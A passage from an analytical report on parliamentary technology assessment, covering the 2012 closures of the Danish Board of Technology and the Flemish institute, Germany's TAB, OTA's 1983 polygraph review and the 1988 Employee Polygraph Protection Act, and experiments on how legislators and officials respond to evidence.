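| Denmark, Board of Technology | Independent institute | 1986 | Board appointed by the minister, no members of parliament | The board | Closed June 2012; successor foundation is an EPTA associate |
| Flanders, Institute Society and Technology | Independent institute attached to parliament | 2000 | Eight members of parliament and eight experts | The institute, after consulting committees | Closed December 2012; research moved to another institute |

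### Denmark

The Danish Board of Technology began as a temporary body in 1986, and an Act of 1995 made it permanent. It became well known abroad for the consensus conference, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions about a technology.

The 1995 Act limited politicians' influence over the board. Its text appears in the 2012 bill to repeal it, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*. Members of the Folketing, the Danish parliament, could not sit on the governing board. The research minister appointed all eleven board members, seven of them nominated by trade unions, employers, local government, research councils and similar bodies. The board set its own programme. Parliament and the government could suggest topics but could not require the board to take them up.

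On 15 November 2011 the centre-left government and all the main parties outside it agreed how to divide the research reserve, a pot of public research money. They raised the reserve by 300 million kroner, to 986 million, and ended the Board's grant to help pay for the increase. The grant had been 10.5 million kroner (about €1.4 million) in 2011, so closing the Board covered roughly 3% of the increase.

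The minister for research, Morten Østergaard, gave the reason in a letter to the parliamentary committee (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). He wrote that the parties had wanted to put money into research, which meant hard choices, and that the decision was no criticism of how the Board had done its job. A single sentence in the notes to the bill mentions a second aim, to open up the field that the Board had covered. That might have been an argument against one public body having the subject to itself, but the notes do not explain it further.

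Protests came quickly, and the best-known came from abroad. Three days after the deal, EPTA (2011) sent the Folketing's president an open letter from the heads and senior staff of ten other offices. They pointed out that the Board was leading a €5.4 million European Commission project to establish parliamentary technology assessment in countries that had none. One signatory, Robby Berloznik, directed the Flemish institute, which his own parliament had decided to close 25 days earlier. In early December the Board's director, Klüver (2011), was circulating a critical editorial from *Nature*.

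On 22 December the chairwoman of the Bundestag's research committee and the members who followed technology assessment for each German parliamentary group also wrote a letter. In *Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure* (Burchardt, Feist and colleagues, 2011), they said they were sure that an evaluation of the Board's work would make the Danes reconsider. They seem to have misjudged the problem, because no Danish party had given bad work as its reason for wanting to close the Board.

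Østergaard introduced the bill on 1 February 2012. The committee reported on 17 April in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). The committee's 29 members, from eight parties, praised the Board's independence, impartiality and fresh thinking, and recommended passing the bill unchanged. The Act, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), received royal assent on 18 June and took effect two days later.

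On the day the Act took effect, a private non-profit foundation took over the Board's name and activities. The state provided some starting capital but no annual grant. Østergaard insisted that the foundation compete for work on the same terms as anyone else. Many organisations had defended the Board during the consultation on the bill, and he took their replies as a sign that the foundation would find customers.

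In September, the committee settled the foundation's relations with parliament in Folketinget's *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (2012). Two members of the Folketing would join the foundation's council of representatives, because the foundation needed a link to parliament to stay in EPTA. A committee that wanted a study would have to apply for the money each time. In its 2013 entry on Denmark, EPTA put the foundation's expected turnover at about 9 million kroner a year, close to the old grant, but the money would come from clients such as local authorities, government agencies, European institutions and charities. The foundation planned rules to keep these funders from influencing the findings, but it could do little to stop them from choosing many of the questions.

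The minister's explanation doesn't fully account for an all-party deal over such a small sum. The same 2013 entry attributes it to "block politics". It says that after ten years of sharp division between left and right, parties on opposite sides talked to each other less and had less use for independent assessments, and that requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen markedly over the previous five years. The entry appears to be the foundation's own account, and the foundation might well prefer to blame the politicians it had worked for. But its staff would have known at first hand whether requests for hearings had fallen.

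*De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, by Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, summarises a different explanation from the scholar Maja Horst. She argues that Danish debate about science lost momentum once it had an official institution, and that many Danes did not know the Board existed despite its fame abroad. The two explanations are compatible, and they resemble what happened to OTA, which many members of Congress respected but few had ever used. A faster or better Board of Technology, with or without AI, would have faced the same vote in 2011.

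### Flanders

The Flemish parliament founded its institute by decree in July 2000. Its four to six researchers used methods ranging from expert interviews to theatre plays. Its board had eight members of parliament, from the various parties, and eight outside experts, and one of the politicians chaired it. In principle, this gave Flemish politicians the stake in the work that Danish politicians lacked.

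According to EPTA's October 2012 account, the closure began in November 2010, when the Bureau, which manages the parliament, set up a political working group to review three of the parliament's four attached institutes. These were the technology assessment institute and the institutes for peace and children's rights. All the democratic parties sent a representative. In May 2011 the Green party's representative walked out, saying that the group was prejudiced and had concluded too quickly that the institutes should close.

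On 24 October 2011 the Bureau decided that the technology institute would stop work by the end of 2012. Its principle was that "what can be done better elsewhere should be done there". The job of informing members could pass to a committee of politicians and scientists, like the one in Catalonia, which the parliament's president chairs. The institute's research would end because the parliament did not think it should pay for research.

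The parliament had meant to keep the advice and drop the research, but it was the research that lasted. Within months the parliament had dropped the Catalan idea, and there is no replacement in EPTA's account. In July 2012 the Flemish government agreed to move the research to VITO, a large technological research institute, along with a significant part of the budget and an offer of jobs for the staff. The government had also considered moving it to its advisory council for science and innovation, which was closer to policymaking. VITO describes itself as customer-oriented and has closer ties to industry and universities, and members of parliament had no special claim on the research there.

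With much of the budget moving to the government, the region as a whole cannot have saved much money. Delvenne and colleagues look to party politics instead. Flemish technology assessment grew out of left-wing opposition to a 1980s programme that promoted high technology and small government, and the green and socialist parties later pushed for the parliamentary institute. Its supporters usually presented it as neutral, which the group thinks played down its political origins. (One of the group had himself campaigned for a similar institute in Wallonia, the French-speaking region.)

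The Green walkout is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because the other parties' representatives stayed, presumably including the socialists, who had helped to found the institute. Party affiliation explains even less in Denmark, where a centre-left government proposed abolishing the assessment office and the parties to its left and right all agreed.

### Why the German office has lasted

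German politicians began discussing technology assessment in 1972 and 1973, prompted by the creation of OTA, but did not resolve to set up an office until 1989. They began with a three-year trial, and the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent in March 1993 after the responsible committee reported favourably on it.

Under this arrangement, the research committee, which added technology assessment to its name, starts the studies and answers for them politically. Scientists outside parliament do the research and write the reports. A cross-party group of rapporteurs, with one or more from each parliamentary group, works between the committee and the scientists and agrees on topics and final texts. The roles overlap slightly because the rapporteurs comment on drafts, but everyone knows who makes which decisions. In Flanders, by contrast, politicians and experts shared one board, while the Danish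 board included no politicians.

The way topics were chosen in 2026 shows why members might care about TAB. According to TAB, the committee's chair, Karl Lauterbach, invited suggestions in the spring, and around 50 came in from all the parliamentary groups and specialist committees. TAB turned these into project plans, the rapporteurs made a first selection, and the committee approved the programme on 24 June. It contains three full projects, nine shorter studies and six topics for brief papers. If each item came from a single proposal, about a third of the proposals succeeded. Opposition members can get a study this way, whereas an ordinary member could not request one from OTA.

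Consensus on the final text also protects the office, because it makes a report hard to disown. The contract may help too, because a majority that is unhappy with the work can hire another institute when the current term ends, usually after five years, instead of abolishing technology assessment. That option appears to be untested, because the Karlsruhe researchers have always won the contract.

The letter of December 2011 is the best evidence that the arrangement creates loyalty. Its signatories, who came from government and opposition groups, wrote on behalf of a foreign institution, the Danish Board, and said they valued being able to draw on TAB in "complex and contested issues". The Danish committee members also admired the Board, but they signed its abolition.

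One drawback is delay. Members proposed topics in the spring of 2026, the first projects start later in the year, and the rest follow in turn until the end of 2027. A member could easily wait 18 months for an answer, which the rapporteurs would then still have to approve. AI could shorten the research and drafting, but not the spring consultation, the wait behind other members' topics or the time needed to schedule the rapporteurs. A cross-party group might well read an AI-assisted draft more slowly than an ordinary one.

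The other drawback is blandness, because when every group has to agree, the safest topics are those that embarrass nobody. The 2026 list includes some of these, such as deep geothermal energy and recycling in the construction industry, but consensus evidently does not keep contested subjects out. The list also has a study of dual-use research (civilian research with military uses) for strengthening defence, which is contentious at German universities, and one on the risks of AI agents. The effect of consensus on the findings is harder to judge, because readers cannot see what an author left out in anticipation of an objection.

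### The network in 2026

EPTA membership is a reasonable guide to which offices still exist. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, do technology assessment or related work, serve a parliament, and have its own budget and secretariat. Associates need not meet all of these requirements and have no vote on the network's council.

In 2026, EPTA's *Full Members* lists fourteen members: Austria, Catalonia, the European Parliament, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. EPTA's *Associate Members* lists ten: Chile, the Council of Europe, Denmark, Japan, Korea, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, the United States (through GAO) and Wallonia. Flanders is on neither list. Wallonia is a member through a university research centre, and a decree to create a parliamentary institute there was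 not adopted before the parliament dissolved in 2014.

The closures did not start a general retreat from parliamentary technology assessment. In 2021 EPTA admitted a Spanish office, founded by the lower house of parliament and a public science foundation, and a Lithuanian committee modelled on Finland's (EPTA, 2021). In 2022 it added the scientific unit of Luxembourg's parliament, which takes over the network's presidency for 2027 (EPTA, 2022). None of the three is an independent institute of the Danish kind. Argentina's office also joined in 2022, but it is no longer on EPTA's list, and neither are the Mexican and Russian associates.

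### How much nine cases can show

The table is only weak evidence that independent institutes are more likely to close than other kinds of office. Both offices that closed were independent institutes, but four of the nine offices are of that kind. If two of the nine had closed at random, both would have been independent institutes one time in six.

The closed offices in Denmark and Flanders each had a similar structure to one that survived. Norway's board takes its members from outside parliament and starts its own projects, as Denmark's did. Catalonia's council mixes politicians with scientific institutions, as the Flemish board did, and the Flemish parliament considered copying it to replace the board. Structure alone therefore cannot explain the closures.

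Other differences between the countries could explain the closures equally well. Both decisions came in the autumn of 2011, at the height of the eurozone debt crisis, when small public bodies were easy to cut. But the Danish parties were moving money into research, and other offices survived the same crisis. Party systems also differ. German parties usually govern in coalitions and often need each other's votes, which makes shared facts more useful to them than to the Danish blocs. Rival advisers also matter. The Flemish government could choose between two existing bodies to take over the institute's research, and the Danish parliament kept its separate council on ethics.

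Cross-party support could have produced both TAB's consensus rules and its long life. The Bundestag debated for some sixteen years before it set up TAB, and by then the idea had support across the parties. If that support was the cause, a parliament that copied the rules without it would get the slowness and little protection. OTA's board was evenly divided by law, but in 1995 the new House majority left its half of the seats empty.

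Survival is an ambiguous measure. The Danish foundation and the Flemish researchers kept working after 2012, so by one count nothing closed, but each parliament lost its own claim on the work. An office can also last for decades because it costs little and annoys nobody, whether or not its reports affect any law.

The documents from the two closures are more informative than the comparison because they record what members said when they decided. The Danish documents show that poor quality and doubts about independence were not the official grounds, and make it unlikely that either was a hidden one. The Flemish documents record a principle that any parliament could use again. Once a commercial AI service can produce a passable assessment in an afternoon, getting assessments elsewhere becomes much cheaper, and it becomes harder for a small office to explain why parliament should pay for it.

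## Did assessments change laws? Studies that trace reports to decisions

A report can change a law without anyone crediting it. Researchers therefore have to infer an assessment office's influence from citations, interviews, the history of particular clauses, or comparisons of a parliament before and after its office closed. All of these methods miss something, and much of the evidence comes from people who worked for the offices.

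### How researchers look for influence

Counting how often bills, committee reports and speeches mention an assessment is easy to do and repeat. But a count misses everyone who used a finding without naming its source, and it gives the same weight to a member who changed her mind because of the assessment and a member who wanted a quotation. It would also include hostile mentions, such as Senator Helms's attack on OTA's missile defence work.

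Interviews can reveal uses that were never written down. Blair, the former OTA assistant director, told Statecraft about a study of whether the electricity system would "fall apart" if Congress let more companies compete to supply power. OTA concluded that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. Most utilities were telling House energy committee chair John Dingell that the industry would collapse, and Blair remembers him as particularly grateful for the study. This is a believable example of conceptual use, because the study made a feared outcome look less likely but didn't provide wording for the law. But Blair used to run OTA's energy programme, and neither he nor Dingell could know what Congress would have done without the study.

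Self-reporting affects the larger European studies too. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) compares eight countries and regions and follows one project in each, such as a Danish project on energy systems and a Norwegian one on online gambling. It draws on interviews, archives, websites and expert judgement. The assessment offices were partners in the research, and an office choosing one project to illustrate its work is unlikely to choose a failure.

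Tracing a clause means working backwards from the text of a law to find out who proposed the wording and what they had read. This is the best way to document instrumental use, but it is slow, depends on good records, and misses reports that stopped a bad clause from being written. Comparing a parliament before and after it closes its assessment office comes closest to an experiment, but the parliament usually changes other things at the same time.

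Researchers also disagree about what to count. The Office of Technology Assessment's chart of how a study progressed, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, puts hearings, staff briefings, legislation and dealings with the executive branch under "policy action". TAMI (Technology Assessment: Methods and Impacts), a European project of the early 2000s, divided impacts more finely into raising knowledge, forming attitudes and starting action. A report raises knowledge if, for example, it gives members an overview of a technology's consequences or shows them where the sides in a conflict really disagree. It forms attitudes if it puts a subject on the agenda or changes how people argue about it. It starts action if someone then commissions more research, sets up a new procedure or passes a law.

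TAMI's scheme is useful because it includes impacts other than legislation and separates learning something from changing one's mind. It has no obvious place for symbolic use, though, and putting an impact in a category doesn't show that the report caused it.

### The polygraph review of 1983

OTA's review of lie detectors is a good test case for the scheme because Congress left extensive records. A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No bodily response is unique to lying, so the examiner has to infer deception from differences between the responses.

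On 3 February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA to review the scientific evidence on whether polygraph tests work. Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican, supported the request. Five weeks later President Reagan issued a directive that let federal agencies require their staff to take a polygraph test during investigations of leaks. According to the committee's report *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), the directive exposed more than 2.5 million people to possible testing. In June the Defense Department proposed using the tests to screen people with access to some kinds of classified information. OTA presented its findings at a hearing on 19 October, eight and a half months after the request, and published the full report, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph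 Testing* (1983), in November.

On TAMI's scheme, the review's clearest effect was to raise knowledge. Earlier reviewers had contradicted each other, some finding the polygraph almost 100% accurate and others finding it little better than chance. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought they had confused the issue by lumping different uses together. It found ten field studies and 14 simulations of acceptable quality, all about investigations of a specific incident, in which the police have usually narrowed the suspects down to a few people. In the field studies, examiners on average classed 86% of guilty people as deceptive, but also 19% of innocent people. The results varied so widely (in one study, examiners misclassified 75% of innocent people) that OTA declined to give a single figure for accuracy. There was almost no research on screening, where an employer tests many people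 without suspecting anyone in particular.

OTA also explained why screening would flag many innocent people even if the test were very accurate. If 50 of 1,000 people are guilty and the test is right 95% of the time, it will flag about 47 of the guilty people and about 47 of the 950 innocent ones, so half of those it flags will be innocent. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, which OTA thought more typical of security screening, the test will flag about 50 innocent people along with the guilty one.

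There is much less sign that the review formed attitudes, at least on the committee that asked for it. The committee had already concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that science did not support the polygraph, and in 1976 it had recommended that the government stop using it. Brooks did not wait for OTA's answer either. On 26 July 1983, almost three months before the hearing, he won an amendment that stopped the Defense Department from changing its rules until April 1984. The review gave the committee better arguments for a view it already held. It did not win over everybody, since six Republicans dissented from the committee's report, including Robert Walker, who later complained that OTA's work came too late. (The report also attacked a plan to censor former officials' writings, so their dissent was not necessarily about polygraphs.)

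### From the review to the 1988 Act

The review's main effect on legislation came five years later, in a law on a subject that OTA had not been asked to study. By the late 1980s, Americans took more than two million polygraph tests a year, most of them given by private employers. In June 1988, Congress banned most tests by private employers with the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*.

The Senate's version of the bill provides the link to OTA. The House wanted to ban testing by private employers, with exemptions for two industries. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, instead distinguished between types of test. Their bill banned screening job applicants and randomly testing employees. It let an employer ask for a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the missing property and there was reasonable suspicion.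 This is close to OTA's distinction between screening and investigating specific incidents. The Senate committee's report, U.S. Congress' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987*, quotes OTA on the lack of research on screening and justifies the bill in the same terms. By the committee's figures, 70% of tests were on applicants, 15% were random and 15% followed a specific incident. That fits the estimate by Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, that the Act eliminated 85% of tests. The final Act kept the exception for specific losses, although it also exempted some jobs by industry, as the House had wanted.

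So a clause in a federal law closely matches a distinction in an OTA report, and the committee that wrote the clause had read at least part of the report. This is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets, but there are several reasons not to give OTA most of the credit.

The timing matters most. Kennedy and Hatch had proposed a total ban in the previous Congress, at least two years after OTA published its review. They could have written OTA's distinction into that bill but didn't. The evidence had not changed by December 1987, when they introduced the new bill, but they needed one that could pass. Trade associations for bankers, railroads, restaurants, grocers and retailers all supported the new bill after opposing the House's ban. The need for business support probably explains why the bill had an exception, and the evidence probably helps explain why the exception covered specific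 incidents.

Even the distinction was not new, as FBI rules had prohibited screening large numbers of suspects since 1980. The Senate committee took many of its safeguards for the remaining tests from Defense Department regulations. Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on polygraphs at work since 1973, and twelve states and the District of Columbia already prohibited most employers from asking for a test. The American Medical Association testified that the polygraph did only somewhat better than chance, and trade unions and civil liberties groups wanted a ban for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Congressional Research Service (1985) had also advised Congress on the validity of polygraphs, in a brief on testing at work.

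Without OTA, Congress would probably still have restricted workplace polygraphs in the late 1980s, but the law might have exempted more industries and been based less on what the tests could do. If so, OTA had a modest effect on the text of the law.

The debates also show how citation counts can mislead. During the House debate in November 1987, Alan Wheat of Missouri told members that OTA's studies found the tests "no better than 85 percent reliable", according to the Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987). A count would record this as uptake, but OTA had refused to give such a number. The closest figure in its review is the 86% of guilty people caught in the field studies, which were about criminal investigations and not job interviews. A count would also miss the Senate committee's statement that a test with 95% accuracy would label 47 innocent people out of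 every 1,000 as guilty. This is almost certainly OTA's worked example, but the committee did not mention OTA there or the assumption that 50 of the 1,000 were guilty.

### What Congress set aside

The 1988 Act does not protect federal employees, the group Brooks and Horton had asked about. Samuel Merritt University's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, a notice about the law, confirms that federal, state and local governments are exempt. Because spies are rarer than thieves, the base-rate argument applies to a government agency as much as to a shop, and probably more.

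OTA's finding on polygraph security screening got through the first three of the five steps from request to action. A committee asked for it, it arrived before the Defense Department could act, and staff read it closely enough to summarise it at length. At the fourth step, belief, it met resistance from the agencies that used the tests most. The CIA told OTA that classified research, which OTA did not review, supported its practice. The National Security Agency said that it valued the polygraph for what people admitted before and after the test, and did not really use it to tell truth from lies.

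That reply points to a flaw in the original request. The committee had asked OTA whether polygraph tests were valid, but not whether they were useful. An agency that wants confessions can accept OTA's entire review and keep testing. At the 1983 hearing, John Beary, a doctor and former Defense Department official, compared the polygraph to a placebo that gets confessions because people believe in it, but damages the careers of innocent people. He also warned that a trained spy who passed would come under less suspicion than before. OTA could have examined these points if the committee had asked it to.

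The finding stopped at the fifth step, action. The bill's sponsors had excluded the agencies from the start. After the Senate passed its bill by 69 votes to 27, the CIA's legislative staff reported in *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988) that negotiators could deal with any remaining concerns in the final text. Eighteen years later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the Energy Department stopped screening applicants and staff without a specific cause. It described the change as closer to the recommendations of a 2002 National Academies review, which also doubted the validity of screening. OTA's 1983 finding seems to have been right, but it made little difference to this part of the government for 23 years.

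### Three German reports

Fewer direct effects are documented in Europe. In *Science Advice to Parliaments*, Grunwald (2026), who heads TAB, writes that the Bundestag has occasionally based decisions directly on TAB reports. He gives three examples from more than 200 reports.

After TAB's study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag's research committee proposed a call for the government to fund research into the health risks of very small particles, which the Bundestag adopted in 2003. On TAMI's scheme this is starting action, although the action was more research, not a safety rule. Bütschi and Almeida (2016), in *Technology Assessment for Parliaments*, note that three other bodies, the OECD, the European Commission and the European Parliament, had a strong influence on how countries governed nanotechnology.

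TAB's 2011 study of a long, widespread power cut concluded that many people would die within days. Ganzevles and van Est trace the project from a preliminary study, through a discussion of the draft with the cross-party rapporteurs, to a public committee meeting. Grunwald credits the study with a critical review of civil protection and with measures to protect the public and infrastructure. It helped that people could remember such a danger rather than having to imagine it, since a snowstorm in November 2005 had cut off electricity to about 250,000 people in western Germany, some of them for days.

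A study on changing the clocks twice a year took the most surprising path. Germany's Christian Democrats passed it on to the European Parliament through their European party group, and in 2019 the Parliament voted to end the practice. Grunwald's claim that the study "led to" the abolition of summer time is too strong, because the European Commission had already proposed ending the clock changes after a public consultation in 2018 drew 4.6 million replies, most of them in favour. The vote could also take effect only if the member states agreed on a common schedule, and they had not done so by 2021, when the changes were supposed to end. If the study influenced the vote, it was because a party took it to another parliament, which no assessment office could have planned.

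As Grunwald describes them, none of the three reports changed the wording of a German law. He says most of TAB's influence is indirect and comes early, while parties are still working out their positions on a new technology. Members have used TAB reports as source material for debates on food waste and data mining, and ministry officials read them for their own work. His account is plausible, and TAB's consensus procedure makes it more so, but he is responsible for the office he describes.

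### Whom committees ask to testify

Cases like these cannot show whether legislators usually want analysis, or when. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You tried to find out using a dataset of 74,082 US congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, at which 755,450 witnesses appeared. In *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, Mclaren describes their 2022 article in the American Political Science Review as the largest study of its kind. They looked at whom committees invited, on the theory that officials and people from research organisations mostly bring analysis, while interest groups and others whom a bill would affect mostly tell members about its political consequences.

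Committees were more likely to invite the analysts when a hearing was not about a particular bill. When it was, committees chose witnesses on more partisan grounds. They also invited fewer officials from government agencies when the president belonged to the other party.

The polygraph hearings fit this pattern. Brooks's committee held its 1983 hearing on the administration's plans, with no bill before it, and heard from OTA and the General Accounting Office. The witnesses at the Senate hearing in June 1987 were New York's attorney general and representatives of trade unions, doctors, polygraph examiners, the Chamber of Commerce and the railroads. Nobody came from a research organisation. The analysis that shaped the Senate's bill was almost four years old by then and had been written for another purpose.

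A committee close to a vote mostly wants to know who will be angry, so it might not use a sound assessment even if one could be finished in two weeks and arrive on time. This weakens the usual argument for AI, which is that it would let an office deliver its report before the vote. Committees have more appetite for analysis before there is a bill, when speed matters less. AI might help more by letting an office study many subjects early, or by helping staff find an old report when a bill makes it relevant.

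Ban, Park and You also used the closure of OTA as a test. They compared committees that had relied heavily on the office with others, and found that the reliant committees invited fewer witnesses from research organisations after 1995, rather than more to replace the experts they had lost. Apparently OTA had helped committees find and use researchers, so losing the office also cut them off from other experts. If that is right, a tool that only writes reports would replace only part of what OTA did.

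The comparison has weaknesses. The election that led to OTA's closure also brought new committee chairs and a new majority with its own views on whom to hear from. Committee staff were shrinking too. The committees that had used OTA most, on subjects such as energy and the environment, were probably the ones where the parties would have disagreed most about experts anyway. Committees can also invite scientists and ignore their advice, so the result shows a change in what Congress heard but not in what it enacted.

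### How large the effect is

Direct effects on the text of a law appear to be rare. Grunwald did not intend his three examples as a full count, but if they were one, about 1.5% of TAB's reports would have led directly to a decision. Even if the true number were five times as high, it would be fewer than one report in ten, and most of those decisions would not be laws. The share for OTA could well be higher, because committee chairs asked for its studies and sometimes had a bill in mind. That share can't be estimated from Blair's examples or the polygraph case, which people remember because they went well.

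Conceptual effects are probably several times more common, but the evidence for them is weaker and consists mostly of advisers' impressions. Bütschi and Almeida, who held discussions with members of parliament from across Europe, are less optimistic than most people in the field. They warn that bargaining can outweigh an assessment, that members may pick out only the parts they agree with, and that many subjects reach the agenda without warning. Ulla Burchardt, the former committee chairwoman who had defended the Danish office, told them that members get no "recognition for the next election" for this work. If she is right, even a legislator who learns a lot from a report has little reason to tell anyone, and interviews are as likely to understate the effect as to overstate it.

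Even in the best-documented case, the hardest part is establishing what would have happened without the assessment. Senators Kennedy and Hatch had OTA's review available for their earlier bill, but there is no record of what they would have done without it. A randomised experiment can make a similar comparison on a small scale by giving evidence to some politicians and not to others.

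## Experiments on how politicians and officials respond to evidence

In November 2014 researchers emailed a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 answered. Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and elderly care, and councillors argue continually about how much of this work private suppliers should do. The researchers asked councillors for their general view on that question, and later in the survey showed them invented figures about two suppliers of a service and asked which performed better.

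The school figures gave the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents, so councillors had to work out the rates. In every version, 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other, so there was one right answer. Some councillors compared "school A" with "school B". In these groups, and in similar ones that compared road suppliers, 73% to 77% chose correctly, and their opinions on private suppliers made no difference.

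Other councillors saw the same numbers for a public school and a private one, and their opinions strongly affected their answers. An estimated 84% to 98% chose correctly when the figures favoured the kind of supplier they strongly preferred, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures favoured the other kind. The pattern also appeared for road maintenance, a much less political subject, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been chance. Councillors who preferred the correct answer did better than those comparing A with B, presumably because some of them chose by the label and happened to be right.

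The researchers expected more evidence to help, so in a third experiment they gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures about rehabilitation centres, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre was better, the gap in success rates between the councillors most and least pleased by that answer widened from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. Most of the change came from the pleased councillors, whose success rate rose from about 77% to 92%, while the others' rate hardly changed. This finding is weaker than the first because the pattern was not statistically significant when the public centre was better.

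The easiest thing for AI to add to a risk analysis is more evidence, but these results suggest that a longer annex would mostly reassure people who already agreed. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes misread the figures about as much as the councillors did, so experience in office didn't seem to reduce the errors.

Good reasons to doubt private schools could lead a councillor to discount one favourable table, but they don't explain why more figures widened the gap, and the researchers had asked for a judgement on the figures alone. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The councillors knew that the figures were invented, a wrong answer had no consequences, and no colleague from another party was there to point out errors in arithmetic. A real committee includes such colleagues, who have good reason to speak up.

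### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) got much more encouraging results from Brazilian mayors. They worked with a non-partisan confederation that trains municipal governments and lobbies for them.

In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores if their own municipality ran it. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial, which they could buy with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the result generally moved their guesses towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. There was little sign that officials accepted only findings that suited them.

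The other experiment measured what municipalities did. At a convention for mayors in 2016, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on trials of letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described the trials and the mayors who came received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so roughly four more municipalities sent letters for every hundred invitations.

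This is better evidence of a causal effect on policy than anything in the assessment offices' record, since nobody could randomise there. But the policy was very easy to adopt, because reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without assembling a majority, and no industry lobbies against them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked by reminding mayors that the letters existed, and that a bare recommendation might have worked as well. The mayors also heard the findings from an organisation they already trusted.

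The Danish and Brazilian results are consistent if the main difference is whether the subject already divides people. Danish councillors had public positions on private suppliers, whereas few Brazilian mayors can have had one on reminder letters. A new technology often starts out closer to the Brazilian case, which agrees with Grunwald's view that TAB's influence comes early, while parties are still working out their positions. This may not last long, because regulation creates identifiable losers. Once they have found allies in a party, the readers of an assessment of the same technology will be more like the Danish councillors.

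### Legislators and their informants

Unlike mayors, who can act alone, legislators mostly act by supporting other people's bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned members of an American state legislature to receive research on pending bills. The research raised the rate at which they cosponsored the bills (formally added their names in support) by 60%, but few members cosponsor any given bill, so the increase was only about five percentage points. When the research was critical of a bill, both cosponsorship and votes for the bill fell. This result is more relevant to risk analysis, which is mostly critical, though it rests on a single bill.

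Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), found that information had the most influence on bills that members were already inclined to support for ideological reasons, as one would expect from the Danish results. He also found that bringing members together to discuss bills seemed to make support for the bills less partisan. A tool that briefs each member separately would not have that effect.

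Who does the briefing also matters. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a 2016 experiment with 81 of the 99 members of a lower house in the south-eastern United States. A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus briefed some members in person on sixteen bills to help military veterans, all with some cost, such as lost tax revenue. A citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned at the legislature, gave other members the same information in person. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about four percentage points, and the advocate's had no effect.

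In three further experiments in a north-eastern state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to support it publicly on Twitter. The messages had no effect either. In the last experiment, no legislator tweeted, whether or not they had received the material.

Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can persuade legislators, but that they are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. The first experiment compared one staffer with one advocate, so differences in personality could explain the result, and an emailed sheet is a weak test. Still, the advocate was well liked, met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him, and was not paid by a company. If legislators found him less credible than the staff, they might well find a company's AI system less credible too, even with identical content. The same system might do better if the parliament's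 own research service ran it and took responsibility for it.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports an experiment with 96 US congressional offices that were interested in child and family policy. Half the offices, chosen at random, received publicly available research material. Trained staff met each of the other offices, asked what it needed to know, and put it in touch with researchers who could help. Over the next six months, about 23% more offices in the second group than in the first introduced at least one child or family bill that mentioned research. The second group was no more likely to introduce child and family bills in general.

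Crowley and colleagues counted both bills that cited a finding and bills that only called for more studies, so the result does not show that the bills were better. By their staff's own account, the offices that met researchers also valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues, but no more for direct use in policy decisions. The National Research Council calls the first conceptual use and the second instrumental use.

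The comparison group had relevant material on request, which is roughly what a simple AI service would provide. Contact with people made the difference. This agrees with the evidence that committees that had relied on OTA heard from fewer researchers after it closed. An AI system can at least ask a staffer what she needs and answer her follow-up questions, which a fact sheet can't, so it would probably fall somewhere between the two groups in the trial.

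### What makes officials value a study

These experiments mostly tested whether evidence had an effect, not which features of the evidence produced it. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) examined the features. In November 2025, the researchers, from Harvard's People Lab, surveyed 1,713 people in American city and county government. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, to isolate the effect of each feature. Participants saw four tables, each comparing two invented programmes for a problem such as evictions or youth crime, and said which programme, if either, they would recommend. The tables covered 15 features, including the size of the effect, how it was measured, the cost and the local politics.

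The size of a programme's effect mattered most. Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. Favourable rather than unfavourable local politics raised the likelihood by about nine points, low rather than high cost by about six, and a good fit with what the city already did by about five.

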